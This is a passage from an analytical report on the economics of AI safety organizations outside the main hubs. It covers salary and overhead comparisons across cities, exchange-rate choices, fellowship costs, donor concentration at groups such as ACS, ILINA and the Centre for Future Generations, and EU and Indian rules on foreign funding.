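Berlin and Prague cost the same because the higher Czech charges offset the lower Czech salary. But the jobs are not equivalent, since FAR.AI wants experienced technical researchers and interface wants a policy researcher. A good machine learning engineer in Berlin would cost much more than €49,200.

Seniority can matter as much as the city. Czech Technical University offers CZK 45,000 to 59,000 a month in its *LLM Agents Researcher* advertisement. The grant would fund 4.5 person-years in Prague at the middle of that range, but only two at the top of Charles University's range. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco offers senior research scientists $200,000 to $250,000, according to Jobera (2026). Even at the bottom of that range, the grant would run out after ten months.

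The formula also favors cheaper cities by keeping overhead at 10%. This comes to $20,000 everywhere, which is about $18,500 per person-year in the Bay Area but only $4,200 in Nairobi. Five people need more desks, payroll work and management time than one, so a real Nairobi budget would probably pay for fewer than 4.8 person-years of research.

### Why a budget uses market exchange rates

Purchasing power parity (PPP) is a conversion rate that equalizes what money buys in each country. As a rough approximation, suppose a dollar exchanged at a bank buys 1.2 times as much in Germany as in the United States, 1.6 times as much in the Czech Republic and 2.8 times as much in Kenya.

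Converting local salaries at purchasing power parity (PPP) makes them look larger in dollars, so the same $180,000 seems to pay for fewer people. The estimate falls from 2.6 to 2.2 person-years in Berlin, from 2.6 to 1.6 in Prague, and from 4.8 to 1.7 in Nairobi. A Prague group that planned this way would hire one fewer person than it could afford.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A founder might adjust a $200,000 grant to $320,000 to account for Prague's lower prices, then divide it by salaries converted at the market rate. That gives 4.2 researchers for a year, but a group that hired that many would run out of money after seven and a half months. The budget has to use the market rate for both the grant and the salaries because the bank exchanges the grant at that rate.

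PPP is useful instead for comparing how well staff can live. On these assumptions, the Prague salary of $51,700 buys about as much as $83,000 would in an average part of the United States, and the Nairobi salary buys about as much as $101,000. San Francisco is much more expensive than the American average, so its $155,000 salary buys less than it would in most of the country. Living standards therefore differ much less than salaries in dollars do.

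### Three pay policies

**One global scale** gives people the same pay for the same job wherever they live. Rethink Priorities, an American think tank whose research includes AI, comes close to this. Its remote staff live in 15 countries. Pay depends on title and experience, and typically ranges from $69,000 for a research assistant to $118,000 for a senior researcher. For a recent AI research job paying $75,900 to $125,400, it used a formula to set the salary and refused to negotiate, citing fairness.

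A global pay scale can remove all the financial advantage of a cheaper country. If a Prague group paid the Bay Area midpoint of $155,000, each person-year would cost about $197,000, because employer charges are much higher in the Czech Republic than in the United States. A grant would then fund slightly less work in Prague than in Berkeley, although the cost of American health insurance would narrow the gap.

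**Local market pay** is based on what other employers in the area offer. interface hires people who live in Germany and advertises a single range in euros, which amounts to local pay even if it has no written policy. It is only partly an example of an AI safety employer, because the job concerns the political economy of AI. *Tenure-track research positions in Complex Networks and Brain Dynamics*, from a Prague research group outside the field, is more explicit, promising an initial salary "matching the local price level" of CZK 55,000 to 80,000 a month.

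**Bands adjusted by location** start from a common scale and reduce it in cheaper places. Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that works on international AI coordination, benchmarks its pay to American salaries. It offers an operations associate $68,750 to $96,082, or £44,711 to £62,485 if paid in pounds. At about $1.33 to the pound, the British range is roughly 14% lower. Its *Fellow* listing gives a range of $80,000 to $140,000 for research fellows in San Francisco or New York, adjusted for other locations.

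Anthropic makes a slightly larger reduction for its safety research fellows, who get $3,850 a week in the United States and £2,310 in Britain, about 20% less. Neither example helps much with setting salaries in Nairobi. London salaries are close enough to American ones that a small adjustment works, but a Kenyan salary band could reasonably be set anywhere between $36,000 and the full American rate.

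Epoch AI seems to have moved from a single global pay scale toward pay bands adjusted for location. In an earlier advertisement, it set pay in dollars according to experience and converted it at the previous year's average exchange rate. By June 2026, it was offering researchers $115,000 to $185,000 depending on "seniority and location", and was willing to pay more for exceptional people in important places. It still averages exchange rates over a year, which protects staff from being paid at an unusually bad rate.

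### The cost of a trainee

Training programs are easier to compare than research groups because several publish a cost per person. MATS is a large AI safety research fellowship in Berkeley and London. Its co-leader, Ryan Kidd, puts the cost of each additional fellow in 2026 at $40,800. The Cape Town fellowship costs almost exactly half as much.

The table lists these two with other recent programs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship* is in San Francisco, while AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* is fully remote.

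| Program | Place | Length | Stipend per month | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Berkeley or London | 12 weeks | $6,400 | $40,800 |
| AI and Society Fellowship | San Francisco | 12 weeks | About $9,200 | Not published |
| Anthropic fellows, US rate | United States | 4 months | About $16,700 | Not published |
| AIAF Fellowship | Remote | 8 weeks | About $6,500 | Not published |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship | Cape Town | 3 months | $3,000 | $20,500 |

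MATS and the Cape Town program last about the same time, and both provide mentors, housing, meals and travel. The MATS stipend is about $17,700 over 12 weeks, compared with $9,000 in Cape Town. This gap in stipends accounts for a little over 40% of the difference in cost between the two programs.

Some of the rest comes from buying less computing. The Cape Town budget on Manifund allots 2% to computing, or about $410 per fellow. For its winter 2027 program, MATS offers up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects, though few fellows can be using all of it, because 12 weeks at the maximum would cost more than the whole $40,800. Some work on the Cape Town program's topics, which include cooperation between AI systems and gradual human disempowerment, needs little computing. But a fellow there who wants to train or repeatedly test large models will need another source of computing.

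Cape Town's program is also much smaller. It had money for six fellows when it published its budget, while MATS was planning for up to 120 at a time. A small program has to spread its managers' salaries over fewer people, so Cape Town might become cheaper per fellow if it grew. Growth hasn't made MATS cheaper in dollars. In *MATS is fundraising for Summer 2025 and could support more scholars*, Kidd put the cost at $35,000 per person, about a seventh less than the 2026 figure.

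Introductory programs cost far less. Manifund's *AI Safety Nepal* asks for $5,527 to run a five-week discussion fellowship and another $5,500 to mentor three to five projects for three months, or $1,100 to $1,800 per project. Both parts together cost about a quarter as much as one MATS fellow. In Manila, the first two grants to WhiteBox Research come to about $5,700 for each of its 13 part-time fellows. None of these participants was doing full-time research on a stipend, so the figures are weak evidence of whether Nepal or the Philippines could run a MATS-style program at these prices.

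The cost per person who ends up working in the field is a better measure than the cost per trainee. Kidd reports that 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. At $40,800 per trainee, that is $51,000 per person who stays. Cape Town would match this if 40% of its fellows stayed, but its first cohort finished in April 2026, so it is too early to know how many will. The MATS figure also includes people who would have entered the field anyway. Such people may be less common in Cape Town, where there are fewer other ways into the field.

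### What does not get cheaper

Cloud companies don't charge customers in Nairobi less for computing. Conference fees are often the same for everyone, and flights to a conference in North America usually cost more from Nairobi than from San Francisco. The Cape Town budget allows only about $1,000 per fellow for travel. ILINA asked donors on Manifund to pay for conference and co-working trips as well as stipends, and ACS Research warns applicants to expect "lots of travel".

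If each researcher in the first table also needed $15,000 a year for computing and travel, the grant would buy 1.0 person-years in the Bay Area and 3.4 in Nairobi, reducing Nairobi's advantage from 4.4 times to 3.4 times. If each instead used $16,000 of computing a month, the grant would buy half a person-year in the Bay Area and about 0.8 in Nairobi. Location matters a great deal for the cost of policy research or a seminar, but much less for experiments on large models.

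Researchers who can work remotely are the other exception. FAR.AI hires in most countries through an employer of record, if people can overlap with the Berkeley working day for two hours. Someone in Nairobi would have to work until 9 or 10 p.m., which will put off some people. The salary starts at $120,000 and varies with experience and location. AE Studio's remote fellowship pays $12,000 for eight weeks, the same amount that ILINA wanted to pay each junior fellow. ILINA cited this kind of competition in its request, saying it wanted stipends in line with other fellowships on AI risk.

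Anthropic's fellowship pays more but competes less directly for local researchers, because fellows must live in the United States, Britain or Canada and have permission to work there. A researcher in Nairobi would have to get a visa and move, and might not come back.

### Retention and fairness

The main argument for lower pay is that a grant buys more research time. If the Nairobi group raised its salary by half, to $54,000, the grant would buy 3.2 person-years instead of 4.8, and each researcher would have to achieve 50% more a year to produce the same amount of work. At AE Studio's rate, which works out at $78,000 a year, the grant would buy only 2.2 person-years.

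Turnover can reverse this result. Suppose a new researcher takes six months to become useful. Someone who earns $36,000 and leaves after a year provides half a year of useful work, at a cost of $75,600 per useful year. Someone who earns $54,000 and stays for three years provides two and a half useful years, at about $68,000 each. The higher salary is therefore cheaper per useful year if it keeps people for three years instead of one, but it wastes money if they would have stayed anyway.

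Nobody seems to have published data on which of these is more common at AI safety groups. The Cape Town fellowship's stipend of $3,000 a month did not stop it from attracting more than 1,000 applicants before applications closed, including people from Oxford and Stanford. But people who accept low pay for three months in an interesting city may not accept it for five years while they have children at school.

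The most detailed reasoning about whether to adjust pay for the cost of living comes from outside AI safety. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), a remote organization that recommends animal charities, considered doing so because staff in expensive cities might stay longer and its money might go further if it paid people in cheap places less. It decided against this partly because it doesn't require anyone to live in a particular place. It considers living in an expensive city a personal spending decision, like choosing a large home or owning a car.

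This argument works well for a remote organization whose staff can move freely. It is much weaker for a Kenyan who can't get an American visa, since living in Nairobi is hardly a lifestyle choice for them. It also doesn't apply when the employer needs someone in a certain city. If an organization requires staff to work in Berkeley every day, they pay high rent because of that requirement, and the organization has good reason to cover it.

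People can also disagree about whether equal treatment means equal salaries or equal living standards. If two researchers each earn $100,000 for the same work, the one in Prague can live much better than the one in a more expensive city. If the employer equalizes living standards instead, the Prague researcher will save less for anything priced internationally, such as a degree abroad, and may resent earning half as much as a co-author. I think unequal pay is a more serious problem when the two work on the same team, because they see the difference every day. A group that hires only in Nairobi can pay local salaries with much less resentment.

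### The effect on local universities

High foreign-funded pay may help a safety group hire researchers but make hiring harder for a university. The lowest salary in the ACS notice, $80,000, is about 16% above the Charles University language group's highest. The gap is wider in philosophy. CETE-P, a Prague research center, offered a postdoctoral researcher in the ethics of AI about CZK 600,000 a year, or $28,700. ACS's minimum is nearly three times that.

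When a university loses a lecturer, it loses research and also the teaching and supervision that produce the next group of local researchers. A few well-paid jobs could do real damage in a country with only a handful of AI specialists. These pay gaps give researchers a reason to leave, but do not show that they have left. Demonstrating a drain would require finding out where safety groups' staff worked before and whether their universities managed to replace them.

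Researchers who don't take a foreign-funded job may also go into industry rather than become lecturers. BASE, which is seeking money on Manifund for a fellowship for Black researchers, argues that its candidates would otherwise probably help companies make AI more capable. BASE has an interest in making this prediction, but it is plausible for people with strong machine learning skills. University jobs are often temporary too. The Charles University contract lasts about 18 months and the CETE-P one 24 to 30 months, so some of these researchers would soon be looking for work even if they chose a university.

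An arrangement like the Cape Town fellowship's might reduce the conflict. The University of Cape Town's AI initiative, a partner in the fellowship, provides research positions, and one of the program's aims is to supply safety researchers to three South African universities. A group that wants a lecturer's time could work with the university in a similar way, for example by paying it for two days of the lecturer's week and leaving the other three for teaching.

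## What organizations' published accounts show

Foreign-funded pay can draw people away from universities, but how long that pay lasts depends on who funds it. Accounts show how much an organization receives and spends, and occasionally how much each donor gave. For AI safety groups outside the hubs, this information is rarely all in one place, so the table combines the groups' own reports and funding pages with their funders' grant lists.

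### Eight groups

SFF is the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A dash means that these sources give no figure.

| Group | Yearly budget and staff | Named funders and known sums | Known money from abroad | Known money that is core funding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations, Brussels | €7.28 million in 2025; 35 staff | Ten funders, no sums | — | — | Income doubled from 2023 to 2025 |
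| SaferAI, Paris | Six named staff | SFF, $311,000 (2025); most others confidential | All | All | — |
| CeSIA, Paris | — | $150,000 for one project, donors not named; SFF (2026) | — | None of the $150,000 | — |
| KIRA Center, Berlin | — | GTR AI Safety Fund, no sum | — | — | — |
| Simon Institute, Geneva | — | Open Philanthropy, $1.46 million over two years; SFF, $400,000 (2025); Astralis, no sum | All | All | Main known donor replaced since 2022 |
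| ACS, Prague | — | SFF, $706,000 (2025) and $1.35 million before matching (2026) | All | All in 2025 | Guaranteed award more than tripled |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | — | SFF, $336,000 (2025); Astralis, no sum | All | All in 2025 | — |
| ILINA, Nairobi | — | SFF, $369,000 (2025) and up to $580,000 (2026) | All | All in 2025 | Guaranteed award fell by two-thirds |

Most of these sums are awards, which can differ from what a group receives. ACS won $706,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, more than twice as much as SaferAI, but $306,000 of it was a pledge to match other donors. Excluding matching pledges, the amounts were $400,000 each for ACS and the Simon Institute, $369,000 for ILINA, $300,000 for the Singapore hub and $200,000 for SaferAI.

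The groups also won different amounts in Speculation Grants before the main round ended. ILINA won $210,000, while ACS, the Simon Institute and the Singapore hub each won $30,000. A group with no reserves may care more about this early money than about the final total.

SaferAI's known funders also include Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, who gave it most of the about $125,000 he had left as a regrantor on Manifund. SaferAI's leaders thought they could use at least €2 million more. SaferAI has since joined FAR.AI's consortium for the European Commission, so it also has some contract income.

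The figure for CeSIA comes from an appeal on Manifund, where it reported having already raised $150,000 for one project, so it is a poor guide to CeSIA's annual budget. CeSIA also teaches accredited university courses and started the ML4Good training bootcamps, which other organizers have repeated about a dozen times around the world.

### The Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has the most detailed accounts in the table. Its seed funding was European and came from the Tanka Foundation and the Dreamery Foundation, which is part of co-founder Steven Schuurman's philanthropy. The Powoki Foundation also gives general support.

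CFG says seven other funders pay for particular programs. Four are American: the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a climate fund at the donor-advised fund sponsor DAFgiving360, Giving What We Can USA, and ACX Grants, which works with Manifund. Much of this money may have nothing to do with AI, because CFG works on biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions as well as advanced AI. The British agency ARIA, for example, pays for a project on how governments could regulate attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

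The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) spent €7.28 million in 2025 and had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The report breaks spending down by type of cost, not by program. If a quarter of the spending went to AI, that would be about €1.8 million.

Spending at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has grown much faster than income. In 2023 CFG received €2.66 million and spent €1.96 million, according to its charity form for 2024 (Centre for Future Generations, 2024). In 2025 its Dutch foundation received €5.42 million, twice the 2023 figure, and spent €7.12 million, 3.6 times the 2023 figure, according to CFG's *Standard form publication requirement*.

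CFG describes the 2025 deficit of €1.7 million as a planned use of reserves from its early core funding. The Dutch foundation's reserve fell from €2.82 million to €464,976 during the year, leaving less than a month of spending at the 2025 rate. The fall was about €646,000 larger than the deficit, and the form gives no reason for the difference. CFG now wants to stay at its present size while it looks for more donors.

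CFG has two legal entities. The Dutch foundation raises money and funds a Belgian association, which employs staff in Brussels. The foundation's form lists €4.77 million of its spending as "gifts", most of which probably went to the association. This would explain why the form shows personnel costs of only €1.97 million, about half of the €3.9 million in the annual report. Adding the two entities' accounts together would count the gifts twice.

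The same arrangement makes it hard to say how much of CFG's money is foreign. A grant from Schuurman's foundation to the Dutch entity is probably domestic, but it becomes foreign when the Dutch entity passes it to Brussels. A Belgian official could reasonably say that CFG's Brussels office depends on money from abroad, although much of that money comes from the neighboring Netherlands.

### Two measures of dependence

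The **largest donor's share** is the amount that donor gives divided by the group's total income. It shows roughly how much of its budget the group would have to replace if that donor left, but not how many donors provide the rest of the income.

The **sum of squared shares** takes every donor into account. If s₁ is the first donor's share of income, s₂ the second's, and so on, then:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

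Economists call this the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure how concentrated a market is. A group with one donor scores 1, and a group with four equal donors scores 0.25. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration.

The Simon Institute has two large grants with published amounts. Good Ventures lists Open Philanthropy's grant of $1,461,194 over two years, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded $400,000 in 2025. Suppose that half of the first grant fell in the same year as the second:

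1. Open Philanthropy's half is $730,597, which brings the year's total to $1,130,597.
2. The two shares are 64.6% and 35.4%.
3. Their squares are 0.418 and 0.125, so H is 0.54.
4. Dividing 1 by 0.54 gives about 1.8 equal donors.

The result is sensitive to missing donors. Astralis also funds the Simon Institute but has not published the amount. If Astralis gave $500,000 in the same year, the largest share would fall to 45% and H to 0.35. Leaving out a donor usually makes a group look more dependent than it is, unless the missing donor is the largest one.

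A list of funders also doesn't show when the same donor gives through more than one of them. Jaan Tallinn funded the whole 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the two grants came from different people. In 2026, Dustin Moskovitz supplied 46% of the fund's main round. He and Cari Tuna also provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. If the Simon Institute's $400,000 had been split in the same proportions as the 2026 main round, Moskovitz and Tuna would have provided 81% of the known total, and H would have been 0.69.

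The next table compares the groups with enough published figures. It also includes WhiteBox Research in Manila because the amounts of its first four awards are public.

| Group | Money counted | Largest donor's share | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteBox Research | Four awards, 2023 to 2024 | 91% | 0.84 |
| Simon Institute, early years | Two funders, up to July 2022 | 68% | 0.57 |
| Simon Institute, later | Two grants, one year | 65% | 0.54 |
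| ACS | 2026 SFF award, before matching | 54% | 0.50 |

The 2022 version of an EA Forum entry, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, lists the institute's early funding. By July 2022, a little over a year after its founding, the institute had received $820,000 from the FTX Future Fund and more than $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FTX collapsed four months later. The institute survived and found another main donor, but both measures of how concentrated its funding is are almost the same as before. Neither measure helps predict whether the largest donor will still be there next year.

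ACS has the lowest scores in the table, but they understate how concentrated its funding is. Tallinn and Moskovitz both gave through the same fund and evaluation process, so ACS could lose both gifts in one bad round. If the fund counts as a single donor, the largest share is 100% and H is 1. For a group deciding where to apply next, the number of separate decision-makers is probably more useful than the number of rich people behind them.

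ILINA's funding shows why the second measure is useful. Tallinn's 2026 award to ILINA was $121,000 outright and up to $459,000 in matching money. If he matches other gifts one for one, ILINA must raise $459,000 elsewhere to receive the full award. Tallinn would then supply 56% of the total, whether the rest came from one donor or ten. H would be 0.51 with one other donor, but only 0.33 with ten equal donors. ILINA would find it much easier to replace one of ten small donors than a single large one.

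The matching rate also has a large effect. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 0.5, 1 and 3 as example rates in its 2025 round. At a rate of 3, ILINA would need only $153,000 from others, and Tallinn's share would be 79%. At 0.5, it would need $918,000, and his share would fall to 39%. A lower rate therefore reduces dependence on Tallinn more, but is harder for a small group to meet. If ILINA raised nothing, it would receive a much smaller award, all of it from Tallinn.

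The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) does not publish how much each donor gives, so neither measure can be calculated for it. In its *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025), CFG says it hopes that eventually no single donor will provide a majority of its annual income, but that this may take time. This suggests that one donor was providing a majority when the board approved the plan in November 2025. If so, H was above 0.25, however many small donors CFG had. Schuurman chairs the board, which probably makes his foundation less likely than an outside donor to stop funding CFG suddenly, but CFG could lose its chair and a major donor together.

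### Gaps in disclosure

SaferAI told Manifund that it had several institutional and private funders from the wider AI safety field but could not publish a detailed list. It offered to disclose more in private, which helps prospective donors but not the public. SaferAI rates how well AI companies manage risk, so readers of the ratings have good reason to ask whether any funder has an interest in the results.

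Donors may have sound reasons to stay anonymous, and a group can keep their names private while publishing much more than most do. The largest share and H can both be calculated from the donors' shares alone. For example, a group could report that Donor A gave 45% of its income, Donor B 30% and five others 5% each, which gives a largest share of 45% and an H of 0.31. Readers still couldn't tell whether Donors A and B got their money from the same person, so the group would have to check this before treating them as separate.

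Some of the gaps exist because funders publish incomplete information. Astralis names grantees without giving amounts. Manifund estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, one of CFG's program donors, has given away about $47 million in total, but Manifund's grant database links only 9% of that to individual grants. Outsiders mostly can't identify the groups that received the other $43 million or so.

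Public registers provide some missing totals. Dutch charities like CFG have to publish their income, spending and reserves within six months of the end of the year. On the standard form, they report income by type of source and don't have to name donors. Reporting the number of employees is optional, and CFG left that field blank but gives the figure in its annual report.

Groups that lobby in Brussels can also appear in the EU Transparency Register. According to LobbyFacts, non-commercial organizations have had to declare their total annual budget there since September 2021, while companies declare what they spend on lobbying. The register is therefore useful for finding a nonprofit's size, but comparing that figure with a company's is misleading. CFG's Dutch foundation, for example, spent about €940,000 on lobbying and advocacy in 2025, around 13% of its €7.12 million budget. If that full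 budget were compared with the lobbying bill of a technology company that spent €5 million, CFG would wrongly appear to have lobbied more. Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, a database built on the register, carries a warning against this comparison.

National registers can contain more detail. Germany's lobby register, for instance, holds the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Audited Financial Statements* (2026), although the institute is American. Unlike a list of grants, such accounts can show what an organization owns and owes.

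Some groups don't appear in any of these sources because a fiscal sponsor receives their grants. ILINA's 2025 grant went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and the Singapore hub's went to Impact Academy Limited. A sponsor's accounts normally combine many projects, so a reader may learn little from them about the one in Nairobi or Singapore. The Singapore hub became easier to trace in 2026, when it began to receive grants directly.

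Some groups also publish information that no register requires. FAR.AI says on its page *We are committed to transparency* that it limits income from commercial AI developers to 10% of its annual revenue and will disclose how much it earns from consulting. This policy would be a good model for SaferAI, which also advises companies. The Simon Institute goes further on donations by publishing its fundraising history since its founding, according to the current EA Forum entry *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*.

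### Patterns in the figures

Five of the eight groups received all of their known money from abroad. This is partly because the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the amounts of most of its awards, while smaller local gifts may not appear in any public list. ACS is part of Charles University, which may give it offices or salaries that no American grant list would include. The KIRA Center's one named funder is in its own city. Foreign donors are probably still the main source of money for most of these groups, but the true share is likely to be lower than 100%.

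The same caution applies to the large amount of core funding. Open Philanthropy's grant to the Simon Institute and all five of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants in the table were for general support. A group that relied on small project grants from local foundations would be much harder to find, and its budget could be quite different.

CFG's spending shows why core funding is valuable. In 2025 it spent roughly €3.5 million, just under half its total, on direct project costs, including staff time on projects. It spent a similar amount on core costs such as management, communications and the office. If project grants paid all of the direct costs and allowed 10% of each grant for overhead, as the Foresight Institute did, they would contribute less than €400,000 toward the core costs. CFG would have to find more than €3 million elsewhere or become a much smaller organization. Other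 groups might count some of CFG's core work, such as public affairs, as a project, so the gap would vary with how a group does its accounts.

CFG also appears to be far larger than the other groups, judging by their known grants. It spent the equivalent of about $8.4 million in 2025, four times the five SFF awards combined. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because an award is only part of a group's income and CFG works on much more than AI, but it would still be misleading to treat CFG as typical.

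Groups that publish accounts are probably better funded than those that don't. An annual report takes staff time, and CFG can afford a chief finance and operations officer. The founder of the Belgrade office was paying its rent himself and had little reason to write a report. Grant databases have a similar bias because they list only groups that received grants. An unpaid team in Bogotá whose applications all failed, or a group whose only donor gave anonymously, would not appear in any of these sources.

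A better-funded organization can still be financially insecure. CFG's accounts show two years of deficits and a nearly empty reserve, while the public information on ACS mainly concerns a large and growing award. Without figures for ACS's spending and savings, outsiders can't tell which organization is in the stronger position.

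## Laws and political scrutiny of foreign funding

All known grants to ACS in Prague and ILINA in Nairobi come from abroad, so a law against foreign donations could force groups like them to close. India and China already restrict such donations. The European Union is negotiating a much narrower measure on lobbying for foreign governments.

### The draft EU directive

On December 12, 2023, the European Commission proposed a directive that would require people and organizations that lobby for governments outside the European Economic Area to join a national transparency register. The Commission calls this lobbying "interest representation" on behalf of third countries. Each EU member state would have to write the directive's rules into its own national law. The rules would cover lobbying for Britain, Switzerland and the United States, but not for Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, which belong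 to the European Economic Area.

Parliament adopted its position on the proposed directive on November 27, 2025, by 392 votes to 88 with 133 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation* (2025). National governments agreed theirs on December 2, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Transparency of interest representation* (2026). The two sides now have to negotiate a common text, which member states would then need time to put into national law. For now, nobody has to register under the directive.

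The proposed EU directive would apply to anyone who sells a lobbying service to a foreign government, and to a company or other body that lobbies for itself if a foreign government is behind its actions. Officials would decide case by case whether a foreign government is behind them. The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a directive* (2025) lists the evidence they should look for, such as ownership, contracts that give decisive influence over strategy, or direct instructions.

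Registered organizations would give their name, address, legal status and the country they represent. The public would also see the main goals of the lobbying and roughly how much the organization receives for it each year, according to the European Parliament. Each organization would get a European registration number.

Diplomats doing their official work would not have to register. Neither would lawyers who represent a foreign government in court or advise it on complying with existing law, or firms that only provide catering or a venue. Parliament also excluded media services and independent academic research.

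Parliament and the member states may still disagree about what counts as lobbying. Parliament's definition includes organizing events, answering consultations, running advertising campaigns and writing position papers. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive on Transparency of Interest Representation* (2025), an earlier draft of the member states' position, covers only communication with public officials and leaves out replies to public consultations. A think tank that a foreign ministry pays to write a position paper would have to register under Parliament's version even if it never contacts an official, but probably would not under the 2025 draft.

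Under both texts, a general grant doesn't count as payment for lobbying if the group would have received it whether or not it lobbied.

### A Brussels group with an American donor

Suppose an AI policy group in Brussels gets its whole budget from a private American foundation and spends it on meeting members of the European Parliament and proposing changes to the AI Act. It would not have to register under the directive, because the foundation is not a government and doesn't act for one. The group wouldn't need the protection for core funding, since a project grant to campaign for one particular amendment would also fall outside the directive, as long as the funder was not a government or acting for one.

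The answer depends mainly on who is paying and what they are paying for. The table applies the draft texts to six cases.

| Who pays | What the group does | Would it have to register? |
|---|---|---|
| Private US foundation | Lobbies on the AI Act with a general grant | No |
| Private US foundation | Campaigns for one amendment with a project grant | No |
| British public agency | Does research and reaches its own conclusions | Probably not |
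| British ministry | Promotes British testing standards to EU officials | Yes |
| Company that a foreign state controls | Advises the company on complying with the AI Act | No |
| The same company | Lobbies EU officials against a new rule | Yes, if officials attribute the company's actions to the state |

The British cases are the most realistic, since British public bodies already pay several groups in the EU. If the British agency ARIA would pay for the Centre for Future Generations' climate project whether or not the center spoke to EU officials, the grant probably wouldn't count as payment for lobbying. If ARIA asked the center to promote particular rules to the Commission, the center would probably have to register. SaferAI's contract to review the UK AI Security Institute's methods is easier to judge, because that work is not lobbying in the EU.

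Parliament also added an exemption for civil society organizations that promote the public interest or fundamental rights. The exemption doesn't apply when they sell a lobbying service to a foreign government, so it would be little help to a group that a British ministry pays to lobby.

The directive could cover an American foundation's grantees if Washington directed the foundation's grants. It would be hard to argue that Washington directs the grants of the main AI safety donors at present, because American officials have spent part of 2026 attacking the movement that many of these donors are linked to.

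The group's American funding would probably be public knowledge anyway. The EU's existing Transparency Register covers lobbying for private interests as well as for governments. Nonprofits that register are asked to name their large donors, broadly those that give more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the budget. A group that wants regular access to senior EU officials usually has to register.

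### Objections to the directive

Nonprofits worry mainly about what national governments will do with the EU text. Power (2025), in *European Parliament Approves Position on Foreign Interest Representation*, sets out the response of Civil Society Europe, a network of nonprofits. He welcomes the exclusion of grants and the limits on penalties, but says the text doesn't make clear when an activity counts as a service or which public-interest work is exempt. He also thinks governments could use the directive to attack critics, and that it would do little to stop foreign interference. His doubt about stopping interference is plausible, since a government that wants to hide its influence is unlikely to let its agents register.

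Parliament's amendments tie the new term "third country sponsor" to the Commission's existing definition, which covers a foreign government or a body whose actions can be attributed to one, so Power's complaint that Parliament left the term undefined is weaker. The vagueness is in the attribution test, under which officials must consider "all relevant circumstances".

The Commission originally wanted identical rules in every member state. Quaritsch (2025) explains that members of Parliament feared this would force countries with strict lobbying laws to relax them for lobbying funded by foreign governments, but not for domestic lobbying. Parliament and the member states both chose minimum standards instead, which allow a country to set stricter rules. This solves the problem but gives a government more room to add burdens on a group it dislikes.

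Supporters of the directive reply that it has safeguards against this. Under Parliament's text, registers must be neutral, authorities must be independent, and governments must prevent organizations from being harmed merely for registering. The text also contrasts the directive with "foreign agent" laws, which put a hostile label on groups that receive foreign money. The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the member states' version bars extra national measures that arbitrarily restrict specific entities.

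In 2020 the EU's top court ruled against a Hungarian law that made nonprofits register and label themselves as foreign-supported once their donations from abroad passed a threshold. But Hungary had adopted the law in 2017, and many small groups couldn't survive three years of lost donations while they waited for a judgment.

Penalties could be among the harder subjects to negotiate. The Commission proposed a maximum fine of 1% of a nonprofit's annual budget, which would be about €71,000 for the Centre for Future Generations' Dutch foundation. Parliament's version would rule out criminal penalties for breaches of the directive itself and normally require a warning first, but it would let authorities suspend or withdraw a registration after serious or repeated breaches. The member states have removed the maximum fine and would let each country choose the kind and level of penalty, as long as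 it is proportionate. A small group that wrongly thinks it is exempt would be much safer under Parliament's version.

The Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *Transparency without Stigmatisation* warns that governments in the Western Balkans and Turkey could present the EU directive as European approval for their own "foreign agent" laws. The directive's safeguards wouldn't bind those governments because they are outside the EU, so an AI safety group in Belgrade could be harmed by a law that imitates the directive but lacks its protections.

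Civil Society Europe would prefer the EU to withdraw the directive or extend it to all paid lobbying, wherever the money comes from. A general register would mean more paperwork for AI policy groups, but it would put them under the same rules as the technology companies that often oppose them. It would also remove much of the stigma of registering, because everyone who lobbied for pay would be on the list.

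### The working group on EU money

In a separate dispute in Brussels over public money, a European Parliament working group examined how the EU itself funds nonprofits and published its report in November 2026. The group did not examine AI organizations that rely on American donations or the registration of lobbyists for foreign governments.

Changes to EU funding could still affect groups that apply for EU grants. They would affect SaferAI and CeSIA less directly, since their known EU income comes from contracts, not grants. Critics also accuse American donors of steering how the EU enforces the AI Act, but neither the working group nor the draft directive covers private influence.

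### India's law on foreign contributions

India's rules are far stricter than the EU proposal and already in force. The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010, or FCRA, covers money from private donors as well as governments, whether or not the recipient lobbies. According to Bhanote's *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, 2026* (2026), a foreign contribution is a donation or transfer of currency, securities or goods above a certain value from a foreign source. A private American grant for a reading group on AI safety can therefore need the home ministry's approval.

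An organization can get a registration certificate, which lasts five years, or ask for prior permission to receive money from one source for one purpose. New groups usually have to start with prior permission, because registration normally requires a group to have existed for three years and to have a record of spending. In 2025 the ministry set a limit of three years to receive money under prior permission and four years to spend it.

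Some of the best-known restrictions date from amendments in 2020. The cap on administrative spending and the single bank account requirement were already law before the 2026 bill, although Outlook Business' *FCRA Amendment Bill 2026 lets government take over NGO assets* describes them as new.

| Rule | Status | Effect on an AI safety group |
|---|---|---|
| Registration or prior permission | In force | It needs approval before it accepts a foreign grant |
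| One designated account at the State Bank of India in New Delhi | In force since 2020 | All foreign contributions must arrive there first |
| No passing foreign money to another organization | In force since 2020 | An Indian charity can't regrant it or act as a pass-through sponsor |
| At most 20% on administration | In force since 2020 | Rent, accounting and managers' pay have to fit under the cap |
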